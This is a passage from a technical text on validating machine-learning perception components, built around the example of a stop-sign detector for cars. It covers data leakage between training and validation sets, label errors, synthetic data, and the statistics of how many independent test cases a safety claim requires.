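Stallkamp and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping all images of one sign in the same set, because otherwise the sets "could not be considered stochastically independent". In an earlier paper, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011), they questioned a Spanish result of 95.5% accuracy because it relied on a random split that preserved only the class proportions. Hawkins also mentions only classes and does not say whether he kept each sign's images together, but a team that follows his example should keep them together. With about 40 signs per class, a 20% share then contains roughly 8 signs, and their 240 images provide much less evidence than 240 independent cases would.

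Working engineers make this mistake too. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker. All six who prepared data or built and tested models had come across leakage, at work or in earlier projects. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another found recordings of the same location from opposite directions, which look different as images but show the same scene. Those who encountered leakage in industry said they caught it in feasibility or pilot work, long before release.

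### Which unit to keep whole

The remedy is to divide the data by a unit larger than the frame and keep everything from each unit in the same dataset. The right unit depends on what will be new to the component when it is used.

| Unit kept whole | What the datasets may still share | What the score then estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The same approach to the same sign | Performance on signs the detector already knows |
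| Approach | The same sign on another day | New approaches to known signs |
| Drive | Streets that another drive also covered | New drives along known streets |
| Place | City, climate and camera | New streets in known cities |
| City | Country and camera | New cities |
| Date | Everything that stays put, such as buildings and signs | Later recordings in known places |
| Patient | Hospital, scanner and laboratory | New patients at known hospitals |
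| Hospital | Equipment makers and national practice | New hospitals |

A shuttle bus on one fixed route keeps passing the same signs, so its developers can reasonably validate it on later drives along that route. A car for general sale will encounter signs it has never seen, so its developers should at least split the data by place. Splitting by drive may be enough for pedestrians and other cars, since they are mostly different on a second drive down the same street. But a stop sign stays in place, usually against the same background, so splitting by drive can put the same sign in both the training and validation data.

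A split by date can be less strict than it looks. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measures this for a network that separates an object's own colours from the light falling on it. The network scored 17.65 decibels with a random split by frame, 17.28 when it trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the random split's inflation over the new-scene score, because the objects, materials and lighting persist through a scene.

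In medicine, splitting data by patient leaves a similar gap. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines datasets of microscope slides from cancer patients. In one dataset, no patient appears in both the training and test parts, but every hospital in the test part also appears in the training part. Slides from the same hospital share stains and scanners, which affects the features that image models extract. For one such model, the typical similarity between two slides was 0.23 if they came from different hospitals, 0.74 for different patients at the same hospital, and 0.90 for the same patient. A model could therefore use a hospital's staining style as a clue to the diagnosis, and a split by patient would not reveal this.

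Splitting the data by the largest unit is not always best. If a team has recordings from four cities and splits by city, it has only four units to divide, so the result depends heavily on which city it sets aside. If the car will only drive in those four cities, the split also makes the evaluation harder than actual use. In that case it seems better to split by place within each city and to treat performance in a fifth city as a separate question.

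### How much leakage changes a score

The clearest driving example is online mapping, in which a car maps lane lines, road edges and crossings from its current sensor data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examined two public datasets commonly used for this task. Both keep each driving sequence within one set, but the cars drove down the same streets repeatedly. In nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, 79% of the validation samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities, 45% of them do.

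Lilja and colleagues drew new boundaries so that almost no validation sample was that close to a training sample, and kept a similar mix of neighbourhoods in each set. They then retrained the published models. For this task, mAP measures how closely the drawn lines follow the true ones. One leading camera model's mAP fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. When they split the nuScenes data by city or district, the same model's mAP averaged 21.4.

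Two further results suggest that the models had memorised the streets. A model trained on the original split correctly drew a side road not visible in any of its camera images. When Lilja and colleagues trained on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, the original validation score rose by as much as 24.9 points, but the score on separate places rose by at most 0.7. A team relying on the original score would have greatly overestimated the value of the extra frames.

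The original and new scores come from models trained on different data and tested in different places, so leakage may not explain the whole 46.5-point drop. Mapping is also unusually vulnerable to leakage because the place determines the correct answer. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so leakage may do less damage when a team compares candidates than when it compares a score with a fixed safety threshold. Some conclusions about design did change, however. For example, training a model to estimate depth as well had appeared to help on nuScenes (59.8 against 56.6), but it brought no significant gain when the training and test places were separate.

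Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, come closer to isolating the effect for object detection. They trained the same small detector twice on drone video, once with a random split and once with a split that kept similar images together, and evaluated both on a test set.

| Data | Split | Validation mAP | Test mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video | Random | 38.0 | 29.1 |
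| Drone video | Grouped | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Blood cells | Random | 92.4 | 85.6 |
| Blood cells | Grouped | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Wheat fields | Random | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Wheat fields | Grouped | 70.0 | 62.5 |

On the drone video, the two detectors performed equally well on the test set, so almost all the difference between their validation scores came from the split. Patil and colleagues work for a company and are promoting their own grouping method, but their result is what one would expect from neighbouring video frames. The wheat rows show the limits of grouping, because even the grouped validation score was 7.5 points too high when the test images came from Asian fields and the others from elsewhere.

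Leakage can matter even when it moves a score only slightly. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, replaced some training images with near-copies of test images, keeping the number of images and the mix of tumour types the same. Average accuracy over five training runs rose from 96.5% to 99.1%, which cut the error rate from 3.5% to 0.9%, and safety limits usually apply to error rates. The share of meningiomas (one type of tumour) that the model recognised rose by 7.5 points. The effect can be much larger. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, cites one in which accuracy on the same brain scans was 94% when the data were split by image slice and 66% when they were split by person.

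However, overlap does not always inflate a score. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a dataset paper on laser scans from an Indian city, compares scores on 306 test scenes that overlap with training scenes and 180 that do not. Models scored 0.33 points higher on the scenes without overlap when there were 12 object classes, and 0.08 points lower when there were 21. The two groups come partly from different routes, which could hide a small effect of overlap. Still, an assessor who finds overlap should measure how much it changes the score before rejecting the result.

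### Leakage through pretrained weights

Even if the team divides its own images perfectly, the validation images may not be new to the model. Developers rarely start training from random parameters. Hawkins's team starts from a network that an autonomous truck had used, because this makes training faster and cheaper. If the truck's training images came from the same German roads, the network could already have been trained on some of the signs in the validation images. Hawkins does not describe the truck's data.

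Public datasets can also have images that appear in both training and validation data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) notes that the 2017 training split of COCO includes images from its 2014 validation split. Stop signs are one of COCO's object classes, so a team could download a detector trained on the 2017 version, test it on stop signs from the 2014 validation images and overestimate its performance. The study found overlap within every dataset it checked. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it classed 1.54% of the test images as "hard" leakage and 1.95% as "soft" leakage from the training images.

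Overlap between training and test data is harder to trace for general-purpose models, because their developers often train them on huge collections and do not publish a full list of the contents. Zhang and colleagues could trace it for pathology models that answer questions about microscope slides, because each slide from the main public cancer archive has a code for its patient and hospital, which an ordinary photograph of a stop sign lacks. One widely used training collection contained 92% of the patients in one test set and 100% of those in another.

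Training a model on data from the same source as the validation set affects its score by varying amounts. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares 20 image models on slides from a cancer archive and from elsewhere, measuring how well each model groups slides by biology instead of by hospital. Models trained on the archive did better on its slides by a median factor of 1.36, but the other models also did better, by 1.26. Of two models trained only on public data from the archive, one did better by a factor of 2.5 and the other by 1.35, so knowing that a model was trained on the archive is not enough to correct its score.

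The most reliable protection is validation data that cannot have been in the pretraining collection, such as unpublished images the team recorded after the weights were released. New images of older junctions do not fully solve the problem for stop signs, since the pretraining images may show the same ones.

### What the validation dataset has to contain

A clean split can still produce a misleading result if the images are unlike the ones the car will encounter. AMLAS asks for four properties in the data, and Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, define them for a general reader:

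- Relevance: the data matches the intended conditions of use. Their example of irrelevant data is a set of only German road signs for a system that will operate in Britain.
- Completeness: the data covers those conditions in suitable combinations. If every photograph of one kind of animal has snow behind it, the set is incomplete.
- Balance: the features in the data, and especially the classes, occur in suitable proportions to each other.
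- Accuracy: the measurements and labels are correct.

Hawkins's car is in almost the same position as the first example. His team removes the signs that do not exist in Britain, but the German images still lack some British signs and do not show signs as seen from a car driving on the left. If his data is the public benchmark, it also contains only daytime recordings, although his ODD includes darkness. The benchmark consists of small pictures cropped around each sign, which can test whether a model names a sign correctly, but not whether it finds one in a full frame (SR1) or wrongly reports one in a frame that has none (SR2).

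The benchmark is also less complete because it leaves out signs with fewer than 30 images, which at 25 frames a second were in view for less than 1.2 seconds. This is sensible in a competition about naming signs, but the omitted signs are likely to include ones that came into view late or that the car passed at speed, and a safety evaluation needs those.

For completeness, Hawkins requires samples of every viable combination of the levels in his ODD. His six conditions give 1,728 combinations, though some will not be viable. The benchmark has about 1,700 physical signs, or roughly one per combination, and most of them are not stop signs. In practice, a team has to cover each level separately and then choose the combinations it has reason to worry about, such as fog in low light.

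### Balanced data and real frequencies

Hawkins also requires an equal number of samples for each type of sign. His team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. Balancing helps training, because a model trained on few examples of a class may learn not to predict it. It also helps validation by providing more examples of rare conditions. If only a tenth of driving is at night, 1,000 approaches in natural proportions would include 100 at night, while a balanced set would include 500.

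But the average over a balanced set is not the rate the car will experience on the road. To estimate that rate, developers measure each condition separately and weight it by its share of actual use:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of condition k in use) × (miss rate in condition k)

Suppose detector A misses 2% of stop signs by day and 10% by night. On a validation set that is half day and half night, A misses 6%. If a tenth of the approaches to stop signs in actual use happen at night, A's expected miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Detector B misses 4% by day and 6% by night.

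| Detector | Day | Night | Half-and-half dataset | One-tenth night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 6% | 2.8% |
| B | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4.2% |

B looks better on the balanced set, but A would miss fewer signs overall unless more than a third of the approaches were at night. The team might still prefer B, because A's 10% miss rate at night may be unacceptable even if the car rarely drives at night.

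The weights should be shares of approaches to stop signs, not of hours or miles, since a car that does most of its night driving on motorways will meet few stop signs at night. Before release these shares are estimates, so the calculation is worth repeating with a range of them. If 20% of the approaches were at night, A's rate would rise to 3.6%. Weighting cannot make up for missing data. A set without night images has no night-time miss rate to weight, and a set whose night images all come from well-lit streets gives the wrong rate because it leaves out darker streets.

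False alarms should be weighted in the same way, using the real frequency of the signs, trees and advertising boards that the detector might mistake for a stop sign. Weighting matters even more for the test dataset. Paterson and colleagues write that this verification data need not be balanced or complete and tends to contain extra difficult cases, so an unweighted average would usually make the detector look worse than it is on the road.

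### Errors in the labels

A miss rate measures how often the component disagrees with the labels, and people make mistakes when they label images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets and asked people to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. The rate for stop signs may well be lower, because they are easy to recognise up close, but even 1% would be twice the limit of 0.5% missed approaches.

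Label errors can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If labellers mark ten other signs as stop signs among 1,000 real ones, a perfect detector will appear to miss about 1% and fail. Overlooking real stop signs is more dangerous. Suppose a detector misses 8 of 1,000 signs, or 0.8%, and the labellers overlooked 5 of those 8 because they were badly faded. The dataset then contains 995 labelled signs, of which the detector misses 3, and the measured rate of 0.3% is within the limit. People and detectors tend to find the same signs difficult, so this is a realistic possibility.

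Many teams look for label errors by reviewing cases where the model's output differs from the label. This would find the ten false stop signs but none of the five faded ones, because both the model and the labellers missed them. If a team reviews and corrects only the labels of apparent misses, the measured miss rate can only fall. The team should also review a random sample of apparent successes and empty frames.

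Hawkins's team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their boxes. Each box must contain the whole sign, even any part hidden behind a branch, so that different labellers draw the same box for the same sign. Random checks are worthwhile, but finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 labels is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. It also seems useful for labellers of stop signs to start with the closest frame of an approach, where the sign is legible, and follow the sign back to 80 metres. They can then compare their labels with a road authority's list of signs, which does not depend on how visible a sign was in the video.

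### When synthetic images may count

Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to record often enough. Hawkins's data has too few images with heavy rain, so his team adds synthetic images. The team uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checks a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy.

Synthetic images are useful for finding weaknesses. If a detector misses a sign in a photograph with a little synthetic rain added, developers have good reason to collect real images of rain. A success is weaker evidence, because synthetic rain may be easier to see through than real rain. The team can test this at a rain level for which it has both real and synthetic images. If the detector misses 4% of signs in real medium rain but only 1.5% in synthetic medium rain (invented figures), its score in synthetic heavy rain is probably also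 better than it would be in real heavy rain.

It therefore seems reasonable to count synthetic cases towards a pass only if three conditions hold. The detector should behave similarly on real and synthetic images wherever the team can compare them. The team should report the synthetic results separately, so that thousands of easy synthetic cases do not hide a few failures on real images. The method that generated the validation images should also differ from the one used in training, because a model can learn to handle only the kind of synthetic fog it was trained on.

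Altered copies do not add independent cases either. Ten versions of one photograph with different amounts of rain show how the detector responds to rain, but they still show only one sign. All ten must stay in the same dataset as the original, or the team will reintroduce the leakage that the split was meant to prevent.

### Checking a split

An assessor can begin by asking which unit, such as the patient, the developers kept together when they split the data. Developers often don't record this. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, could confirm a split by patient in only 4 of 16 publications. It recommends treating an unstated unit as a warning sign.

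Next, the assessor can compare identifiers to check that no sign, drive, patient or other chosen unit appears in both datasets. Where identifiers are missing, the assessor can use GPS positions instead. The 5-metre test of Lilja and colleagues is too narrow for stop signs, because two frames recorded 70 metres apart can show the same sign. It is better to compare the positions of the signs themselves.

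A similarity search can find copies that identifiers miss. Software turns each image into a list of numbers and finds the training image closest to each validation image. Patil and colleagues treat a similarity above 0.95 as a near-duplicate, but no threshold suits every method and dataset. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* compares shrunken brain scans pixel by pixel. Every test image matched a training image at a threshold of 0.95, and 91% did at 0.99. Huang and colleagues' search detected only 5.8% of the image pairs known to come from the same patient, and it wrongly flagged 60% of the test images in a dataset correctly split by patient. An assessor should first try the search on pairs whose relationship is known, and should not take an empty result as proof of a clean split.

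Developers should divide the original images before they make altered copies. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical AI, adds that they should use only the training data to calculate any preprocessing settings, such as the average brightness used to normalise images. The assessor should also check that the division has stayed fixed. One engineer in the study by Babu and colleagues blamed leakage on constant re-splitting, which moves old validation images into the training dataset. New recordings from a validation street should join the validation dataset.

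If some overlap remains, the assessor can score the unaffected validation cases separately, as *BhopalMLS* does, after checking that they are about as difficult as the rest. If the two scores differ noticeably, the developers should compare the score on the unaffected cases with the pass criterion, even if there are few of them.

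## How many validation cases are needed

If a team removes every sign from the validation dataset that also appears in the training data, the remaining dataset may be small. Whether it is too small depends on the pass criterion. The criterion for missed stop signs requires the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate to be at most 0.5%. A few dozen approaches cannot show that, even if the detector misses none of the signs.

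### When the detector misses nothing

Suppose a detector finds the sign in all of 100 independent approaches. Its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate, over all the approaches it could meet, may be higher. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 37% chance of missing no signs in 100 approaches (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

In general, a detector with a true miss rate of p finds all n signs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the team needs enough approaches to bring this probability down to 5%:

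(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction in the second line because ln(1 − p) is negative. The same formula works for other confidence levels, with 0.01 or 0.0001 in place of 0.05.

| Limit on the miss rate | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99% | Cases for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 180 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 | 1,838 |
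| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |

For 95% confidence, n is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the miss rate after n cases without a miss, so 100 perfect approaches show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

The stop-sign criterion therefore needs at least 598 approaches, or about 3,000 miles of driving, assuming the earlier invented figure of 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The approaches must be independent, and the team must weight them if their proportions differ from those in real use. Each condition with its own limit, such as fog, needs its own count of approaches.

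The 95% confidence level means that a detector whose true miss rate is exactly 0.5% would pass about one time in twenty, and a worse one would pass less often. The probability that a detector that has passed is good enough also depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, so it may not be 95%.

### When it misses some

Most detectors will miss a few signs. The exact binomial limit, which statisticians also call the Clopper–Pearson limit, covers this case. If the detector misses k of n signs, the upper 95% limit is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of only 5%:

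Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approaches out of n. When k = 0, the formula reduces to the one above. The table applies the formula to the 0.5% criterion and also shows the chance that each of two good detectors, with true miss rates of 0.1% and 0.25%, would pass.

| Misses allowed | Approaches needed | Highest measured rate that passes | Chance of passing at a true 0.1% | Chance at a true 0.25% |
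|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 0% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 947 | 0.11% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 0.16% | 87% | 39% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 0.24% | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | 3,390 | 0.29% | over 99% | 77% |

The minimum of 598 approaches is a poor choice for most teams. A test of that size screens out bad detectors as well as larger tests do, but it rejects almost half of the detectors that are five times better than required. About 2,000 approaches seems a more sensible target if the team expects its candidates to miss around 0.1% of signs.

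The team should choose a row before it runs the detector. Suppose it plans for 598 approaches, sees one miss, and then collects another 349 to try to pass under the second row. The second chance raises the probability that a detector exactly at the limit passes from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise the probability again.

When a requirement sets a minimum score, such as the 95% of frames in SR1, the lower confidence limit must reach that minimum. A detector that finds the sign in 480 of 500 independent frames scores 96%, but its lower limit is 94.2%, so the result does not show that it meets SR1. With 1,920 of 2,000 frames, the score is the same but the lower limit is 95.2%, which is enough. If the team compared the score itself with the requirement, many bad detectors would pass on small datasets. For example, a detector that truly finds only 94% of signs has a 44% chance of scoring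 95% or more on 100 frames.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through a stricter stop-sign example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They want 99.99% confidence that their component misses a sign without warning the car in fewer than 0.2% of cases. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, it can therefore make at most 148 such misses, a measured rate below 0.15%.

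They then drop the assumption that the car only ever meets the conditions it was designed for. A car built for German roads may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If 0.05% of cases fall outside, the limit for the remaining cases drops from 0.2% to 0.15%:

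(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

On the same 100,000 images, that reduces the permitted misses to about 105. Even this fairly simple calculation relies partly on expert judgement, because the 0.05% cannot come from counting alone.

### Why 30,000 frames may be worth 1,900

All these formulas assume independent cases, which frames from one approach are not.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results (found or missed) of two frames from the same approach. If the detector misses 5% of frames and ρ is 0.5, then once it has missed the sign in one frame, it has a 52.5% chance of missing it in any other frame of that approach. For N independent frames, the variance of the measured miss rate would be p(1 − p)/N. With m frames per approach, the correlation multiplies this variance by a factor called the design effect:

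design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. For example, 30,000 frames from 1,000 approaches, with 30 frames per approach and a correlation of 0.5 within each approach, have a design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. They are as informative as about 1,900 independent frames.

This can change whether the detector passes. Suppose it misses the sign in 4.5% of those frames, and SR1 allows up to 5%. If the team treats all 30,000 frames as independent, the upper confidence limit is 4.7% and the detector passes. With about 1,900 effective frames, the limit is roughly 5.3% and the detector fails.

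A faster camera that recorded 300 frames per approach instead of 30 would give the team 300,000 frames, but only about as much information as 2,000 independent frames. The effective number of frames can never exceed the number of approaches divided by ρ, so the team has to record more approaches to increase it substantially.

A team can estimate ρ by comparing how much the miss rate varies between approaches with how much it would vary if all frames were independent. This works badly when there are few misses, and not at all when there are none. In both cases, assuming a correlation of 1 is safer, which means counting each approach, rather than each frame, as one case.

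Approaches can be correlated too. Suppose the team drives past each of 60 signs ten times and the detector never misses. If the correlation ρ between approaches to the same sign is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 600 approaches are equivalent to about 162 independent ones. The upper limit is then 1.8%, whereas 600 independent approaches would have met the 0.5% criterion. Shared weather and season can also correlate approaches, so 600 signs recorded in one dry week in June are equivalent to fewer than 600 independent cases.

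The example by Kläs and colleagues depends heavily on whether the images are independent. If their 100,000 images came in runs of 30, with a correlation of 0.5 within each run, they would provide only as much information as about 6,450 independent images. At 99.99% confidence, the allowed number of missed images would then fall from 148 to about 15, which is equivalent to one miss among the 6,450.

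### Generalisation bounds

Generalisation bounds from learning theory are another way to put an upper limit on the true error. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on the data at hand and its expected error on new data from the same source.

The simplest such bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to one fixed model and n independent cases:

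P(true error − measured error ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

With 598 cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an ε of 0.05. If a detector misses none of those cases, the upper limit on its true miss rate is therefore 5%, whereas the exact binomial calculation gives 0.5%. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 60,000 cases to reach 0.5%. It is weaker because it holds for the average of any measurement between 0 and 1, such as IoU, and ignores the fact that the count of a rare event varies little. The exact binomial limit is therefore better for counting misses.

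A model is "fixed" if nobody chose it using the data on which it is then measured, which rules out the training dataset. A bound based on the training error has to cover every model that training could have produced. For a list of M models, this means replacing 0.05 with 0.05/M, and a team can make the same correction when comparing many candidates. But a network has practically endless possible settings, so theorists measure how flexible a whole family of models is instead.

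The oldest such measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that some model in the family could label correctly whatever the correct labels were. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives the resulting bound in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024):

gap < √( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Here d is the VC dimension, N the number of training images and δ the accepted probability of being wrong. Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a modern network, and the team has ten million training images. With δ at 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.55, so a detector with no training errors could be wrong on 55% of new images. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 3.5 billion training images, and lowering it to 0.005 would take more than 500 billion. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 0.012 with only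 10,000 images separate from the training set, however large the network is.

Much research therefore goes into finding better measures of complexity. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) studies "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds, which add a complexity term to the measured error. It argues that an accurate complexity term is essential for tight bounds on large models, because enlarging the sample brings diminishing returns.

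EASA's guidance nevertheless requests that applicants provide quantifiable generalisation bounds (objective LM-04) and check them on the test dataset (LM-14). But EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points applicants to bounds that they obtain during testing and that do not depend on the model's complexity. It notes that these bounds require a large test dataset as well as a training dataset. In practice, an applicant therefore still has to count independent cases.

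EASA also commissioned Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis to carry out a two-year project called MLEAP. They tried several bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and advising drones on how to avoid collisions. The executive summary of the *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024) concludes that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. It also warns that some of the measures behind such bounds are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a model that scores better on them may do worse on new data. The consortium recommends using other analyses alongside the bounds, including statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

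This leaves applicants with a lot of freedom but little guidance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which covers more kinds of AI, and took comments on it until 12 August. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on its separate proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

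For a stop-sign detector, a complexity-based bound would currently add very little to a count of approaches. The bound might be worth calculating for a small network with a few inputs, such as one that replaces a lookup table.

### Where counting stops working

A few vehicles can collect enough data to test a limit of 0.5% in a few weeks of driving. Safety analyses sometimes set far lower limits. If the car could miss only one stop sign in ten million, the rule of three would require 30 million independent approaches without a miss. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, that would take 150 million miles of driving. The labels would also have to be almost perfect, since one wrong label in a million would produce ten times as many apparent misses as the limit allows.

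Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their work on the problem began with requirements for a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour in some safety-critical systems. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years, and the count would start again whenever engineers changed the software.

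Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that standard statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software. They also conclude that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fix faults, do not remove the need for this testing.

Butler and Finelli also reject the idea of running several separately written programs and relying on them not to fail together. The reliability calculation only works if the programs fail independently. Experiments cannot confirm this at such low failure rates, because measuring how often two programs fail together takes as much testing as measuring how often one extremely reliable program fails. They do not think the other arguments for independence are strong enough to let engineers assume it.

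Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They consider testing, reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice, and find that each can support only limited claims and that even combining them is not enough to reach the required level. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also describes the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically as relatively modest.

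This arithmetic comes from work on conventional software, but it does not depend on how the software was developed. A recorded dataset has one advantage over hours of operation, because developers can run a new model on the same images with little extra effort. They still have to collect enough independent cases the first time.

### How to claim more than the count shows

Engineers have several ways to support a stricter claim, and each replaces some of the missing cases with an assumption.

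The most useful way to reduce the number of validation cases is to set a less strict requirement for the component. Suppose the car is allowed to miss at most 9 stop signs in a million, and has a camera and a map of stop signs. If each misses 0.3% of signs and they fail independently, they both miss a sign with probability 0.003² = 0.000009, which meets the target. Showing 0.3% for each takes about 1,000 approaches without a miss, whereas testing the pair directly would take more than 300,000.

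The weak point is independence, as Butler and Finelli warned. If the failures of the two channels have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the result from 9 to about 308 in a million, or 34 times the target. A map and a camera might both miss a temporary sign at roadworks, for example, because the sign is too new for the map and partly hidden from the camera by a digger. Two networks trained on the same photographs have more in common than a map and a camera do, so it would be hard to defend assuming that their errors are independent. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities they cannot measure. By that standard, a car that slows down at every unmapped junction is better than one that relies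 on an unproven correlation of zero.

Kläs and colleagues propose a variant in which the component warns the car when its output is uncertain. If it misses 1% of signs but gives a warning in four out of five of those cases, 0.2% of signs are missed without a warning. The team can count these misses directly, so it does not need to assume independence. This approach still assumes that the car can respond safely to a warning, and that warnings are rare enough for it to do so every time.

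Another approach is to use evidence from before the test. In a Bayesian estimate, the team starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what it believes about the miss rate, and updates it with the results. One convenient kind of prior gives a probability of (1 − x)ᵇ that the miss rate is above x. After n approaches without a miss, this becomes:

P(miss rate > x) = (1 − x)ᵇ⁺ⁿ

The prior therefore has the same effect as b approaches without a miss. With b = 1, which treats all miss rates as equally likely, the team needs 597 approaches to meet the 0.5% criterion instead of 598. With b = 300, it needs only 298.

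The team can justify testing fewer new cases if it has real evidence for those 300 cases, for instance from an earlier version of the detector on similar roads. However, retraining can introduce new failures, and a record from another car may not apply. If the prior is worthless, the 298 new approaches show only that the miss rate is below 1%. Dong and colleagues note that their earlier Bayesian method for self-driving cars did not specify where the prior knowledge should come from.

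When the required miss rate is very low, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. A team that wants to show one miss in ten million after 100,000 perfect approaches would need a prior equivalent to nearly 30 million more perfect approaches. A team with no particular prior knowledge (b = 1) should not expect a clean record to last much longer than it already has. After 598 approaches without a miss, it has only about an even chance of getting through the next 598 without one.

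Dong and colleagues' newer method is meant to get more information from each image. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and estimates the share of inputs in each cell that the model gets wrong. It then weights these shares by how often each cell occurs in use (the operational profile), as in the earlier calculation for day and night.

A photograph then also provides evidence about slightly altered versions of itself. This matters because a model may recognise a sign but miss it after a tiny change in the pixels, which a plain count of successes would not reveal.

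The method assumes that the team knows the operational profile, that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer, and that the altered images resemble what the camera will record. The first assumption is hard to meet for a car on public roads. The method also cannot show how the model behaves on a kind of sign missing from the data. It seems more promising for an underwater robot that inspects the same few structures than for a stop-sign detector. Dong and colleagues also cite two simpler methods that keep ordinary counting but reduce the effort of estimating accuracy by choosing more carefully which operational images to test.

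Finally, a team can combine a numerical claim it can support with qualitative arguments. Kläs and colleagues divide their safety argument into two branches, one showing that the component meets its numerical target and the other showing that the developers have reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The second branch requires developers to make cheap improvements even after meeting the target, so it matters most when the target is lenient.

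Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, defends using numbers in such an argument. He shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all, and therefore expects that standards will not require it. A team that does only what a standard requires may then miss an opportunity to reduce risk that it would have found by quantifying reliability.

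There is no agreed way to convert good engineering practice into an equivalent number of approaches without a miss. An assessor has to judge how many such approaches careful labelling or a thorough hazard analysis should count for, and two assessors may differ widely. It therefore seems best to state the measured limit on its own first, for example "below 0.5% with 95% confidence", and to list separately the assumptions behind any lower figure.

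## Training candidates and choosing among them

The case counts so far, such as 598 approaches without a miss, apply to a single detector that developers did not choose using those approaches. Developers almost always use validation scores to choose the best of dozens of candidates, so they have to work out how much the validation score overstates the chosen candidate's performance.

### One round of development

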